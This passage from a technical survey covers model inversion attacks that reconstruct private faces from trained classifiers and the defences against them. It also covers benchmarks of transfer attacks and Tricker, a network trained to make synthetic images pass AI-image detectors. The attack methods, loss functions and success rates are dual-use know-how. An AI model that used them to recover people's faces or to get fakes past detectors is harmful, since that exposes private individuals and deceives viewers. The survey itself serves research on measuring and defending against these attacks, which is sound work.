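In PPA, Struppek and colleagues also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with the Poincaré distance, a measure from hyperbolic geometry. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target's raw score for the person is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that person. This gradient is −0.5 at $p = 0.5$ but only −0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so the search almost stops once the model gives the person a high probability, even if the image is a poor likeness. The Poincaré distance still gives a useful gradient at high probabilities. Going back to cross-entropy reduced accuracy from 94% to 76%. Adding a realism term from a critic, as in GMI's prior loss, reduced it from 94% to 79%, presumably because it made the faces more like those in the public collection and less like those in the private one.

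PLG-MI, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, divides the latent space by identity. For each private person, the attacker runs all the public faces through the target model and picks those that it scores highest for that person. If the person is a young man with fair hair, most of the selected faces will have fair hair too. A class-conditional GAN then trains on these groups, using the private identity $\tilde{y}$ as the class label:

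$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\mathbb{E}\big[D(G(z,\tilde{y}),\tilde{y})\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}(T(A(G(z,\tilde{y}))),\tilde{y})\big].$$

The first term rewards faces that fit the group, and the second rewards faces that the target model $T$ assigns to the person even after a random transformation $A$, such as a crop, rotation or change of colour. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ is the highest raw score among the other people minus the person's own, and its gradient does not fade as the model's confidence rises. An attacker who wants the face of employee 412 now sets the label to 412 and searches only the faces that the generator makes for that label.

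The gain was largest when the public faces differed from the private ones. With a GAN trained on FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 celebrities, PLG-MI reached 55% against a VGG16 trained on CelebA, compared with 5% for KED-MI.

StyleGAN2 generates a face in successive layers. IF-GMI, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2024, first optimises the latent vector and then alters the intermediate results between those layers, within limits that keep the face realistic. The figures for IF-GMI in the table come from *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026).

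| Attack | Target model and its data | Attack accuracy | Earlier attack in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | VGG16, CelebA | 28% | Pixel search, 0% |
| KED-MI | VGG16, CelebA | 72% | GMI, 21% |
| PPA | ResNet-18, FaceScrub | 88% | GMI, 13%; KED-MI, 6% |
| PLG-MI | VGG16, CelebA | 97% | KED-MI, 63% |
| IF-GMI | ResNet-152, FaceScrub | 99% | PPA, 88% |

An attack tends to score lower in papers on later attacks than in its own. GMI fell from 28% to 21%, and KED-MI from 72% to 63%, on nominally the same task. KED-MI scored 6% in the PPA test partly because its simple GAN was designed for faces of 64 by 64 pixels and had to produce much larger ones. The attacks have clearly become stronger, but the last two columns make each improvement look larger than it was.

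### Attackers who see only labels

All these attacks read the target model's gradients. BREP-MI, by Mostafa Kahla and colleagues (2022), works with a service that returns only a name. As *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes it, the attack makes small changes and uses the resulting changes of label as its signal. It starts from a generated face that the service already labels as the person. It then tests $N$ points at distance $R$ around the latent vector, in random directions $u_i$, and moves in the direction

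$$\hat{g} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(G(z + R u_i)) \neq y\big]\,u_i,$$

where $f$ returns the label and the bracket counts only the points that lose the label $y$. If steps to the right, up and down all keep the name and a step to the left loses it, the attack moves right. Once every point keeps the name, it increases $R$ and continues. The search thus moves away from the borders with other people, towards the middle of the region that the model assigns to the target. The assumption is that faces in the middle are the most typical of the person.

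*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023) presents LOKT, which turns the label-only problem back into a white-box one. It trains a version of AC-GAN on public faces and uses the target model to label the generated faces. The auxiliary classifier learns to predict these labels and becomes a surrogate on which the attacker can run any of the stronger white-box attacks. The attacker queries the target only to train the surrogate, so one set of queries covers every identity, whereas BREP-MI needs new queries for each person.

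An attacker can also use a diffusion model instead of a GAN. In *Unstoppable Attack* (2023), the diffusion model takes the target's label as a condition, so the attacker only has to specify which person to reconstruct.

### The class and the individual

An earlier attack used a GAN while the target model was still in training. Briland Hitaj, Giuseppe Ateniese and Fernando Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, considered collaborative learning, in which several participants train a shared model without showing one another their data. Each participant trains on its own data and uploads only the changes to the model. Suppose that one hospital has pictures of class A, and a malicious participant has none:

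1. The attacker downloads the shared model, which has begun to learn what class A looks like.
2. Using that model as the discriminator, the attacker trains a generator to produce samples that it assigns to class A.
3. The attacker gives these samples a false label, class C, trains on them and uploads the changes.
4. To keep its own pictures in class A, the victim's training now has to teach the model how they differ from the fakes. The next download therefore contains more detail about class A.

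The attacker needs no public pictures, because the shared model keeps improving as a discriminator. The attack recovered handwritten digits and faces. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018), Luca Melis and colleagues objected that it recovers only what the members of a class have in common, not any particular record. The results looked like private data because each class contained similar pictures, all of the same digit or the same person's face.

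The same objection applies to attacks on finished models, but how much it matters depends on what the classes are. In face recognition, each class is a person, so the features its images share are what that person may want to keep private. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a chest X-ray classifier and reported 71% accuracy, but its classes were seven diseases, so a reconstructed image could show typical pneumonia, as a textbook X-ray does, without exposing any patient.

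Two experiments by Torp and colleagues support the view that inversion recovers shared features. In one, they shuffled the labels of FaceScrub, so each "person" was a random mixture of people. A ResNet-152 memorised 99.6% of these labels, but PPA's reconstructions were much further from the training photographs than usual (1.25 against 0.77 on a scale based on FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network). The researchers take this as evidence that memorisation does not cause the leak. The result is weak evidence about memorisation in general, because a mixture of people has no common face to find, and a different attack might still extract individual photographs.

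In the other experiment, they deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every photograph before training. PPA's accuracy was 59% against the resulting model, compared with 63% against a model of similar accuracy trained on whole photographs. The attack cannot have copied the deleted pixels from the model, so the remaining 2.2% must have been enough to identify the person, and the GAN supplied a plausible face around them.

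*A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measures an attack's coverage, the share of private photographs that have a reconstruction nearby. If a person has five private photographs, an attack that reproduces all five and an attack that reproduces the same one five times both have an accuracy of 100%, but the first has higher coverage and exposes much more. Against a VGG16 trained on 50,981 photographs of 1,000 people, PPA had an accuracy of 97.7% and a coverage of 0.32. "Nearby" means similar in the features of a neural network, so even the reconstructions near the covered third are not copies.

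Li and colleagues also introduced a score that starts from the private photographs. It assigns every reconstruction to the nearest photograph, takes the average distance $\bar{d}_i$ for each photograph $i$ that receives any, and computes

$$\text{DDCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{matched}} \frac{1}{\bar{d}_i + c},$$

where $c$ is a constant that stops very small distances from dominating. Photographs with no match add nothing. If two of five photographs have matches at distances 0.5 and 1, and $c = 1$, the score is (0.67 + 0.5)/5 = 0.23. Producing the same face a thousand times does not raise it.

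Most photographs remained unmatched, and these usually had more complex features than the matched ones. To match more of them, Li and colleagues added a second generator, adapted to produce faces that the target model classifies with high confidence. Coverage rose from 0.32 to 0.39 with no change in accuracy, so even an attacker with full access to the model still matched only a minority of the photographs.

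### Who judges the likeness

Attack accuracy depends on a second classifier, and a generated face can fool both that classifier and the target. In an early experiment with handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues trained a target model on the digits 0 to 4 and gave the attacker only the digits 5 to 9. When GMI tried to reconstruct a 0, it produced a 6, which the target model classified as a 0 because its training data contained no 6s. The second classifier had been trained on all ten digits and rejected such images, so GMI's accuracy was only 8%. In face recognition, the second classifier usually lacks this advantage because it is trained on the same people as the target.

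Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, replaced it with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that accepts both pictures and text. They showed Gemini each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the person and asked whether it depicted the same individual. On real photographs, Gemini said yes to 93.8% of matching pairs and 4.4% of non-matching ones. They re-evaluated 27 set-ups, including these:

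| Attack | Private faces | Public faces | Target model | Second classifier | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | ResNet-18 | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | ResNet-18 | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | Faces in works of art | ResNet-18 | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| KED-MI | CelebA | CelebA | VGG16 | 73.1% | 69.5% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | VGG16 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
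| KED-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | VGG16 | 42.5% | 38.1% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | VGG16 | 88.7% | 48.5% |

(FFHQ is a collection of 70,000 faces from the photo site Flickr.)

Much of the improvement from one attack to the next disappears in this re-evaluation. With public faces from CelebA, PLG-MI's lead over KED-MI shrinks from 26 points to 4. The attack that used faces from art scored 1.6%, below Gemini's false-positive rate on real photographs, so it may not have reconstructed anyone. LOMMA, which uses several extra models to avoid overfitting the target, scored highest at 79.9%. Under the old measure, its accuracy was 90.1%, lower than PLG-MI's.

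Ho and colleagues explain the false successes as adversarial examples that transfer from the target model to the second classifier. The second classifier still assigned 89% of the PPA images that Gemini judged to be failures to the intended person. When the researchers gave random names to photographs of strangers, the classifier matched only 0.9% of the photographs to those names.

The strangers are a poor comparison, however, because the second classifier has to choose one of 530 people. A reconstruction with the right hair, age and face shape may be a bad likeness and still resemble the target more than anyone else on the list, whereas a random stranger has no such advantage. The classifier and Gemini therefore measure different things, and both can matter. An attacker with a list of employees' photographs needs only the closest match, while an attacker who starts with nothing needs a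 face that somebody would recognise. Even a poor likeness can reveal the person's sex, which an attribute classifier identified correctly from 94% of KED-MI's faces.

Still, the second classifier is plainly a poor measure of likeness. For PLG-MI with CelebA faces, it accepted 98.5% of the reconstructions that Gemini accepted and 99.5% of those that Gemini rejected, so its verdict did not help predict Gemini's. Gemini is the more credible of the two because Ho and colleagues report that its answers agreed well with people's.

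Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed the judge differently. They scored the same reconstructions with an ordinary Inception network and with an adversarially trained one, which should rely more on features that people can see. Switching from the ordinary judge to the adversarially trained one lowered PPA's measured accuracy from 82% to 46% for an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, but raised it from 43% to 90% for a strongly adversarially trained ResNet-152. Smith and colleagues conclude that the usual judge underestimates the leak from adversarially trained models. The results could also arise because a judge shares more mistakes with a target trained in the same way, the problem that Ho and colleagues describe. Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as the truth, and which model appears to leak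 more depends on the judge used.

### Hiding the outputs

A service can defend itself by returning less information. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes a defence that alters the probabilities to mislead the attacker but never changes the top label. Accuracy therefore does not fall, but customers can no longer trust the probabilities. BREP-MI is unaffected because it uses only the label.

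*Robust Privacy* proposes to hide the label changes too, by making the released prediction constant in a neighbourhood around each input, so that an attacker learns nothing from small steps. But BREP-MI takes larger steps as it proceeds, so the neighbourhood would have to be large, and a large neighbourhood will sometimes give two different people the same prediction. None of this helps against an attacker who has stolen the model, and most of these attacks assume the attacker has.

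### Changing how the model trains

Label smoothing, a common training technique, lowers the target for the correct class slightly below 100% and divides the difference among the other classes. With ten classes, one per person, and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the correct class gets $1 - \alpha + \alpha/10$ and each other class gets $\alpha/10$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, found that a positive factor makes model inversion easier, while a negative factor makes it harder. For $\alpha = -0.05$, the targets are 1.045 and −0.005. Probabilities can't reach these values, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. According to *Model Inversion Attacks*, this steers the attacker's search away from the private samples.

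The defence, NegLS, looked very strong until Smith and colleagues adapted the attack to it. They raised PPA's learning rate tenfold and replaced its loss with cross-entropy, either plain or with the same negative smoothing. With the smoothing, the gradient with respect to the person's score in the example above is $p - 1.045$, which never falls to zero. They tried these changes on nine defences. The table gives most of their results for a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, with the ordinary Inception network as judge. "Strongest attack" is the best of standard PPA and the two adapted versions.

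| Defence | What it changes | Test accuracy | Standard PPA | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | Limits what the outputs reveal about the input | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO | Weakens the link between the input and internal features | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| TL-DMI | Trains only some of the layers on private data | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| RoLSS | Removes shortcuts between late layers | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% |
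| MIDRE | Blanks out random parts of the training pictures | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| Trap-MID | Plants a hidden pattern for the attack to find | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS | Uses negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| AT-AT | Rewards reliance on patterns that people cannot see | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

A model defended with Trap-MID leaked more under the adapted attack than an undefended model did under the standard one. The loss of accuracy also varies with the data. On CelebA, RoLSS kept the strongest attack to 7.2%, but the model's own accuracy fell from 84.5% to 53.7%, and a model that recognises people so poorly has little information about them to leak.

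Some of the extra successes may be faces that Inception misidentifies as the target. But the adapted attack also reduced the FaceNet distance between the NegLS model's reconstructions and the real photographs from 1.22 to 0.80, about the same distance as standard PPA achieved against the undefended model. The low figures for NegLS under standard PPA were therefore due more to a stalled search than to missing information. Torp and colleagues' tests had already suggested this. On a smaller ResNet-18, IF-GMI reached 93% against NegLS without adaptation.

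### The conflict with adversarial robustness

AT-AT, the one defence in the table that held, comes from Torp and colleagues. It adds a second term to the training loss:

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \min_{\delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y').$$

The small perturbation $\delta$ makes the current model classify a picture of person $y$ as person $y'$. Adversarial training would teach the model to ignore $\delta$, but AT-AT teaches it to answer $y'$, so it relies more on faint patterns and less on the visible face. An attacker trying to reconstruct the person's face therefore recovers less of it. Torp and colleagues trained ten networks, half of them with AT-AT, which reduced PPA's accuracy from 84% to 6.5%.

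AT-AT makes a classifier more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Torp and colleagues found that MID, BiDO and TL-DMI do too, though they weren't designed to. Across 18 models, accuracy under very small perturbations predicted the leak almost perfectly. Each percentage-point reduction in the leak came with a loss of about 0.3 points of accuracy under perturbations of 0.0025 per pixel. At 8 of 255 brightness levels, a standard perturbation size about twelve times as large, every model in the study already got every picture wrong, so the owner of an ordinary model has little robustness to lose. The loss does matter to someone who wants both protections, so Smith and colleagues regard AT-AT as a demonstration and not a practical defence. They also adapted their attacks only in generic ways, and an attack designed for AT-AT might do better.

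Attackers' reconstructions from a model defended with AT-AT fail, even though its accuracy is within a fraction of a point of the undefended model's. This is compatible with a theorem by Zhang and colleagues, which implies that accurate models must leak. They proved that the more a sensitive feature helps a model to predict the label, the closer an ideal attacker can get to that feature's true distribution. The theorem does not require the features to be visible, however, so an attacker may recover what the model uses to recognise employee 412 without learning what the person looks like.

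### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a provable guarantee about individual training records. Training adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the finished model. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$P[M(X) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(X') \in S] + \delta,$$

where $M$ is the training procedure and smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, apart from the tiny $\delta$, no outcome can become more than 10.5% likelier because one record was included.

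Zhang and colleagues could not train a useful face recogniser under this constraint, so they tested the defence on MNIST. GMI still revealed private information at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and tightening $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 sometimes helped the attacker. This is consistent with the proof, because the guarantee only hides whether a particular image of a 7 was in the training set, and the attack recovers features that thousands of 7s share. Noise that prevents the model from learning the peculiarities of single images may even push it towards those shared features.

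For faces, the guarantee is weaker than it looks because it covers each photograph separately rather than the person. The CelebA models were trained on about 30 photographs of each person. Across 30 photographs, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{30\varepsilon}$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it rises from 1.105 to about 20. Guaranteeing $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for a person would require the model to be almost the same with or without all 30 of their photographs, and such a model could hardly recognise them.

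## Benchmarks that compare generators with attacks computed image by image

Researchers who propose a new attack on classifiers usually choose the competing attacks, target models and settings for their own tests. AdvGAN, for example, probably outperformed PGD largely because it was compared with a weak version of PGD. A benchmark makes such comparisons fairer by running many attacks on the same pictures and target models, with the same limit on how much each picture can be changed.

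Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, give an example of how much the choice of baseline matters. They tested IR, VT and TAIG, three attacks that average gradients over many altered copies of an image, each against a simpler attack that altered its copies in the same way and computed as many gradients. The simpler attack was stronger in all three cases, so the success of IR, VT and TAIG may have come mostly from averaging, which any attack can use, rather than from the ideas their inventors proposed.

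### The 2026 transfer benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran about a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. They tested the altered photographs on eight standard classifiers (four convolutional networks and four vision transformers) and five defended ones. Unless they state otherwise, the surrogate was a ResNet-50, also one of the eight standard classifiers.

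The usual starting point for an image-by-image attack is MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to iterated FGSM. At each step it updates a running total of gradients,

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1},$$

and moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of $g_{t+1}$. If a pixel's gradient changes sign for a single step, the total can keep the pixel moving the same way. This makes the attack less dependent on the surrogate's peculiarities. Momentum raised the average success rate from 27.7% to 38.3%.

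Three of the generators in the benchmark are:

- CDTP, the perturbation generator that Naseer and colleagues trained on paintings and cartoons.
- GE-AdvGAN, a successor to AdvGAN that replaces part of the generator's training gradient with one computed on copies of the picture with altered frequencies.
- LTP, which trains its generator to change the surrogate's internal features as much as possible.

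If $f_l(x)$ stands for the features in layer $l$ of the surrogate, LTP's generator $G$ maximises

$$\|f_l(x) - f_l(x_a)\|_2^2,$$

where $x_a$ is the picture after $G$ has altered it. The idea is that different classifiers have more in common in their middle layers than in their final scores. *NAT* (2025) reports that the generator reaches this goal mainly by disturbing a few neurons that respond to similar concepts, and leaves most of the layer alone.

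Wang and colleagues also list DiffAttack among the generators, but it searches a diffusion model's latent space separately for each image, so it has no training computation to spread over many images. The table gives average success rates. The last column is the benchmark's own average, and the other two are averages of its figures for individual models, excluding the ResNet-50.

| Attack | Source of the changes | Seven standard models | Five defended models | All 13 models |
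|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One gradient step | 28.5% | 28.9% | 30.3% |
| MI-FGSM | Ten steps with momentum | 34.3% | 31.5% | 38.3% |
| DiffAttack | Latent search for each picture | 45.2% | 43.6% | 48.2% |
| GE-AdvGAN | Trained generator | 50.7% | 51.2% | 52.2% |
| CDTP | Trained generator | 76.7% | 54.3% | 69.6% |
| LTP | Trained generator | 87.5% | 52.7% | 75.1% |
| DRA | Gradient steps on a retrained surrogate | 88.2% | 82.3% | 86.4% |
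| OPS | Gradient steps with random alterations | 96.5% | 82.0% | 91.2% |

DRA retrains the surrogate before attacking it, so that its gradient points away from real pictures of the class. OPS computes gradients while randomly transforming and perturbing the picture.

LTP dates from 2021 and has a higher average than all but five of the nearly one hundred image-by-image attacks. On standard models, LTP is within a point of DRA, whose lead comes almost entirely from defended models. MI-FGSM is weak by comparison, so a paper that tested a new generator only against it could report a large improvement even if several existing attacks were stronger than the generator.

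The 13-model average also favours attacks that used the ResNet-50 as their surrogate, because it includes their white-box results on that network. MI-FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 99.9% of the time, and its average falls from 38.3% to 33.1% when that result is excluded.

### Which surrogate each generator used

Wang and colleagues do not name the surrogate for each generator. Their general rule implies that it was a ResNet-50, but at least one generator, DSVA, learned from the features of two other networks, DINO and MAE.

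The success rates suggest that GE-AdvGAN did not use the ResNet-50 either. It fooled that network 68.1% of the time, and a generator trained with the ResNet-50's own gradients should do better. It fooled a VGG-16 90.1% of the time. Four image-by-image attacks that used specially trained surrogates also did worse against the ResNet-50 than against the VGG-16. MTA, for example, succeeded on 68.7% of pictures against the ResNet-50 and 89.8% against the VGG-16. LTP and CDTP fooled both networks at least 97% of the time, so they may or may not have used the ResNet-50.

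An earlier set of results suggests how much such choices can matter. It appears in *TransferAttack*, the software library by Wang, Yin and colleagues on which the benchmark runs. The surrogate for most attacks was then a ResNet-18, and both sets of results include the same four types of vision transformer:

| Attack | Earlier average on the transformers | 2026 average |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 29.3% | 22.8% |
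| LTP | 74.2% | 78.9% |
| CDTP | 25.6% | 60.8% |

CDTP was weaker than MI-FGSM on these transformers in the earlier results and far stronger in 2026. The transformers had not become easier to fool, since MI-FGSM did worse in 2026. CDTP's gain of 35 points probably came from a different surrogate or a different training run. Its rank is therefore weak evidence about the method unless the surrogate and the training data are known.

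### The same surrogate for every attack

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same ResNet-152 for every generator and for the image-by-image attack. They took 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all ten target models classified correctly and allowed changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The image-by-image attack takes 100 steps with momentum. At each step it adds noise to the picture, resizes and shifts it, and drops random patches of the perturbation, so that the result depends less on the particular network and the exact picture.

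The table shows the target models' accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. GAPF was the best generator. CDA is another name for CDTP.

| Attack | Three older convolutional networks | Four vision transformers | All ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 41.3% | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| GAPF | 9.3% | 81.2% | 52.9% |
| Image-by-image attack | 6.8% | 45.8% | 31.1% |

GAPF nearly matched the image-by-image attack on older convolutional networks, the same kind of network as the surrogate, and beat it on a VGG-19. It was much weaker against the transformers. Many papers test only older networks, and such tests would have missed most of the difference.

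Li and colleagues gave the image-by-image attack an advantage by choosing its combination of alterations after trying many others on the same ten models, while running the generators with their published settings. This cannot explain a gap of 22 points, because the three best combinations were within 0.04 points of one another. The attack also needs 100 gradient computations for each picture, while a trained generator needs a single pass.

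Comparing the generators with a weaker image-by-image attack would have reversed the result. Iterated FGSM with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate left the target models with 87.8% accuracy, while every generator left them with less.

DRA's rank also depends on the attack it is combined with. Li and colleagues combined its retrained ResNet-50 with two attacks. With iterated FGSM, retraining reduced the accuracy left after the attack from 87.8% to 48.6%. With their stronger attack, retraining raised it from 35.7% to 51.1%, making the attack less effective. Wang and colleagues combined DRA only with MI-FGSM. Retraining the surrogate can strengthen a simple attack, but an attacker who already has a better one may gain nothing from it, at least against undefended models.

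Wang and colleagues advise against comparing attacks from different categories, because an attacker can combine them. That reason applies less to generators. According to Li and colleagues, a generator cannot directly adopt the modifications that made their image-by-image attack strong, because it doesn't compute its changes to a picture in steps. An attacker has to choose between training a generator and attacking each picture separately, so comparing the two is useful as long as the comparison includes computing time. Wang and colleagues do not report running times, though they note that many recent attacks owe their strength to computing gradients on many copies of each picture.

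### Success rates on an adversarially trained model

One of the five defended classifiers had been adversarially trained. LTP's success rate against it was 41.1%, compared with 40.0% for FGSM, which is the oldest attack in the benchmark and needs the least computation. LTP's lead over FGSM was therefore about one point, down from 59 points on the seven standard models. CDTP reached 42.1% and GE-AdvGAN 41.2%.

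Even the 40% is misleading, because the benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, including labels that were wrong before the attack. Adversarially trained classifiers make more ordinary mistakes than standard ones. The lowest success rate of any generator against this model was 38.4%, so the model's ordinary error rate may be about that high. If it misclassifies 380 of the 1,000 original pictures, then FGSM caused about 20 new errors among the remaining 620, or 3%, and LTP caused 31, or 5%.

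The results of targeted attacks support this reading. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one chosen wrong label, which an ordinary mistake will rarely match among 1,000 classes. M3D, the best generator in the targeted tests, succeeded on an average of 62% of pictures against the seven standard models other than the ResNet-50, but on 0.2% against the adversarially trained model.

In the untargeted tests, the image-by-image attacks DRA and OPS had success rates of 70.8% and 60.9% against the adversarially trained model, so it is not immune to transfer attacks in general. The generators' performance also depends on the defence. HGD, which removes noise before classification, reduced MI-FGSM's success rate to 17.9% but hardly affected LTP, which reached 97.3%. DiffPure, which purifies each picture with a diffusion model, limited LTP to 26.0% and GE-AdvGAN to 45.3%. An average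 over the five defences therefore doesn't reliably predict how a generator will do against any one of them.

### Tricker and the detectors of synthetic images

*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained network with image-by-image attacks on a different task. The attacker starts with a synthetic picture and tries to make a detector accept it as real. The study attacked four detectors that distinguish AI-generated pictures from photographs: D³, GramNet, RINE and SPAI. The synthetic pictures came from five generators, including BigGAN and two versions of Stable Diffusion.

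The trained network, Tricker, is an autoencoder with about 8 million parameters. It is not a GAN, because it has no discriminator. It redraws each picture in a single pass, having learned to minimise

$$-2 \log p_D(\text{real} \mid T(x)) + 5\,\text{RMSE}(x, T(x)),$$

where $T(x)$ is the redrawn picture, $p_D$ is the detector's probability, and RMSE is the typical change to a pixel as a fraction of the full brightness range. If the detector gives a picture a 1% probability of being real, the first term is 9.2. The average change in the tests was 5.7 of 255 brightness levels, which makes the second term only 0.11. Fooling the detector therefore dominates training until the probability reaches about 95%, and after that the network gains more from making the picture look like the original.

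Awad and colleagues trained a separate Tricker for each combination of detector and image generator, using 4,000 pictures, and tested it on 2,000 others. They measured recall, the share of synthetic pictures that the detector still catches. Average recall was 90.4% before any attack. With white-box access, Tricker reduced it to 0.71%. Among the image-by-image attacks, MIG reduced it to 1.56%, MuMoDIG to 0.35% and PGD to 2.9%. MIG and MuMoDIG use gradients averaged along a path of intermediate pictures. Nearly all synthetic pictures evaded detection under all four attacks, so the white-box test shows little difference between them.

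Tricker's changes were the least noticeable on average by LPIPS, at 0.04 compared with 0.19 for MIG and 0.15 for MuMoDIG. The comparison is uneven, because MIG and MuMoDIG could change any pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, while Tricker had no fixed limit but was penalised for its typical change. Against GramNet, however, both image-by-image attacks changed the pictures much less than Tricker did.

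Tricker was weaker than MIG and MuMoDIG when the attacker built the attack with access to one detector and used it on another. It left average recall at 68.0%, compared with 45.8% for MIG and 51.1% for MuMoDIG. Results varied widely between pairs of detectors. When Awad and colleagues also switched to pictures from an unfamiliar image generator, a Tricker trained on RINE left GramNet with 6.2% recall, but one trained on GramNet left RINE with 96.4%, about what RINE achieves with no attack. An attacker who cannot test the target has no obvious way of knowing which result to expect.

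Ordinary image processing also weakened Tricker more than its rivals. The table shows recall when the attacker has access to the detector and the pictures are processed after the attack, as they might be on a website.

| Processing after the attack | No attack | Tricker | MIG | MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| JPEG compression | 55.1% | 32.2% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
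| Blurring | 86.1% | 59.2% | 25.4% | 37.1% |
| Shrinking to half size | 81.1% | 24.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Enlarging to double size | 89.4% | 13.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Part of Tricker's decline comes from testing it on unfamiliar image generators. The 0.7% was measured on pictures from the generator on which each Tricker had trained. The figures after processing average over all five generators, so four fifths of those tests involve an unfamiliar one. An unfamiliar generator can weaken the attack a great deal even without processing. Against D³, Trickers trained on other generators left 42.6% recall on unprocessed BigGAN pictures. The 13.9% after enlarging might therefore have little to do with the enlarging.

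When the target is a different detector, Tricker adds almost nothing to the effect of JPEG compression. Compression reduces recall to 55.1% without an attack and to 54.8% with Tricker. Awad and colleagues also report that compression helps Tricker in this setting, because recall under the attack is 68.0% without compression. Most of the drop comes from GramNet, which detects 93.5% of uncompressed synthetic pictures and 0.5% of compressed ones.

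### How many pictures repay the training

Tricker's main advantage is speed, since it alters a picture in 0.013 seconds. Awad and colleagues calculate how many pictures an attacker must alter before the time saved exceeds the time spent on training:

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{T_{\text{train}}}{t_A - t_{\text{Tricker}}} \right\rceil.$$

Here $T_{\text{train}}$ is the training time, $t_A$ and $t_{\text{Tricker}}$ are the times the image-by-image attack and Tricker take per image, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

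Training Tricker against D³ took 292 seconds an epoch for an average of 32.8 epochs, a total of 9,578 seconds (about 2 hours and 40 minutes). MIG took 15.78 seconds per picture, 15.77 seconds longer than the trained Tricker. Including training, Tricker therefore takes less time than MIG when attacking 608 or more pictures.

Against GramNet, Tricker took only 47 minutes to train, but it had to attack 7,956 pictures to save that much time over MIG. The number is high because GramNet's gradients are quick to compute, so MIG needed only 0.37 seconds per picture. The table gives the results for all four detectors.

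| Detector | Training time | MIG, per picture | Break-even against MIG | Break-even against MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 160 minutes | 15.78 s | 608 | 1,730 |
| RINE | 168 minutes | 7.79 s | 1,296 | 4,693 |
| SPAI | 195 minutes | 8.85 s | 1,322 | 4,998 |
| GramNet | 47 minutes | 0.37 s | 7,956 | 5,954 |

MuMoDIG is faster than MIG against every detector except GramNet, so the result again depends on which attack the generator is compared with. For D³, using MuMoDIG instead of MIG as the comparison nearly triples the number of images needed.

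The formula also leaves out the 4,000 training pictures. Someone with only 608 pictures to alter would have to generate thousands more before training, though this is easy for anyone who runs the image generator. An attacker who trained a separate Tricker for each of the five image generators would need about 3,040 pictures in total to break even against D³.

More importantly, the formula treats the attacks as equally effective, which is roughly true only with white-box access and no later processing. Against a different detector, Tricker lowered recall by 22 points and MIG lowered it by 45, so an attacker would need about twice as many Tricker pictures to get the same number of additional ones past the detector. That hardly matters to a spammer who can generate unlimited pictures and doesn't care which ones get through. For someone who needs one particular picture to pass as a photograph,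 training a generator isn't worthwhile, and the slower attack is the better choice.

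## Studies of whether people notice generated attacks

An image that evades a detector may still look wrong to a person. An unrestricted adversarial example works only if people identify its content correctly and don't suspect tampering. Song and colleagues had crowd workers name the digits in their images, and Zhao and colleagues asked people how natural their images looked. Many other researchers rely on automated measures.

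### Why distances and quality scores are not enough

Two changes to an image can have nearly the same pixel distance even when one is much easier to notice. Brightening a whole 224-by-224-pixel photograph by 5% of the full range changes it by a Euclidean distance of 19.4. Painting a white square of 11 by 11 pixels on a black part of it changes it by 19.1. Nearly everyone would notice the square, but few people would notice the brightening without seeing the original. The largest change to any one pixel distinguishes these two cases, but it is the same for the square as for a single white speck.

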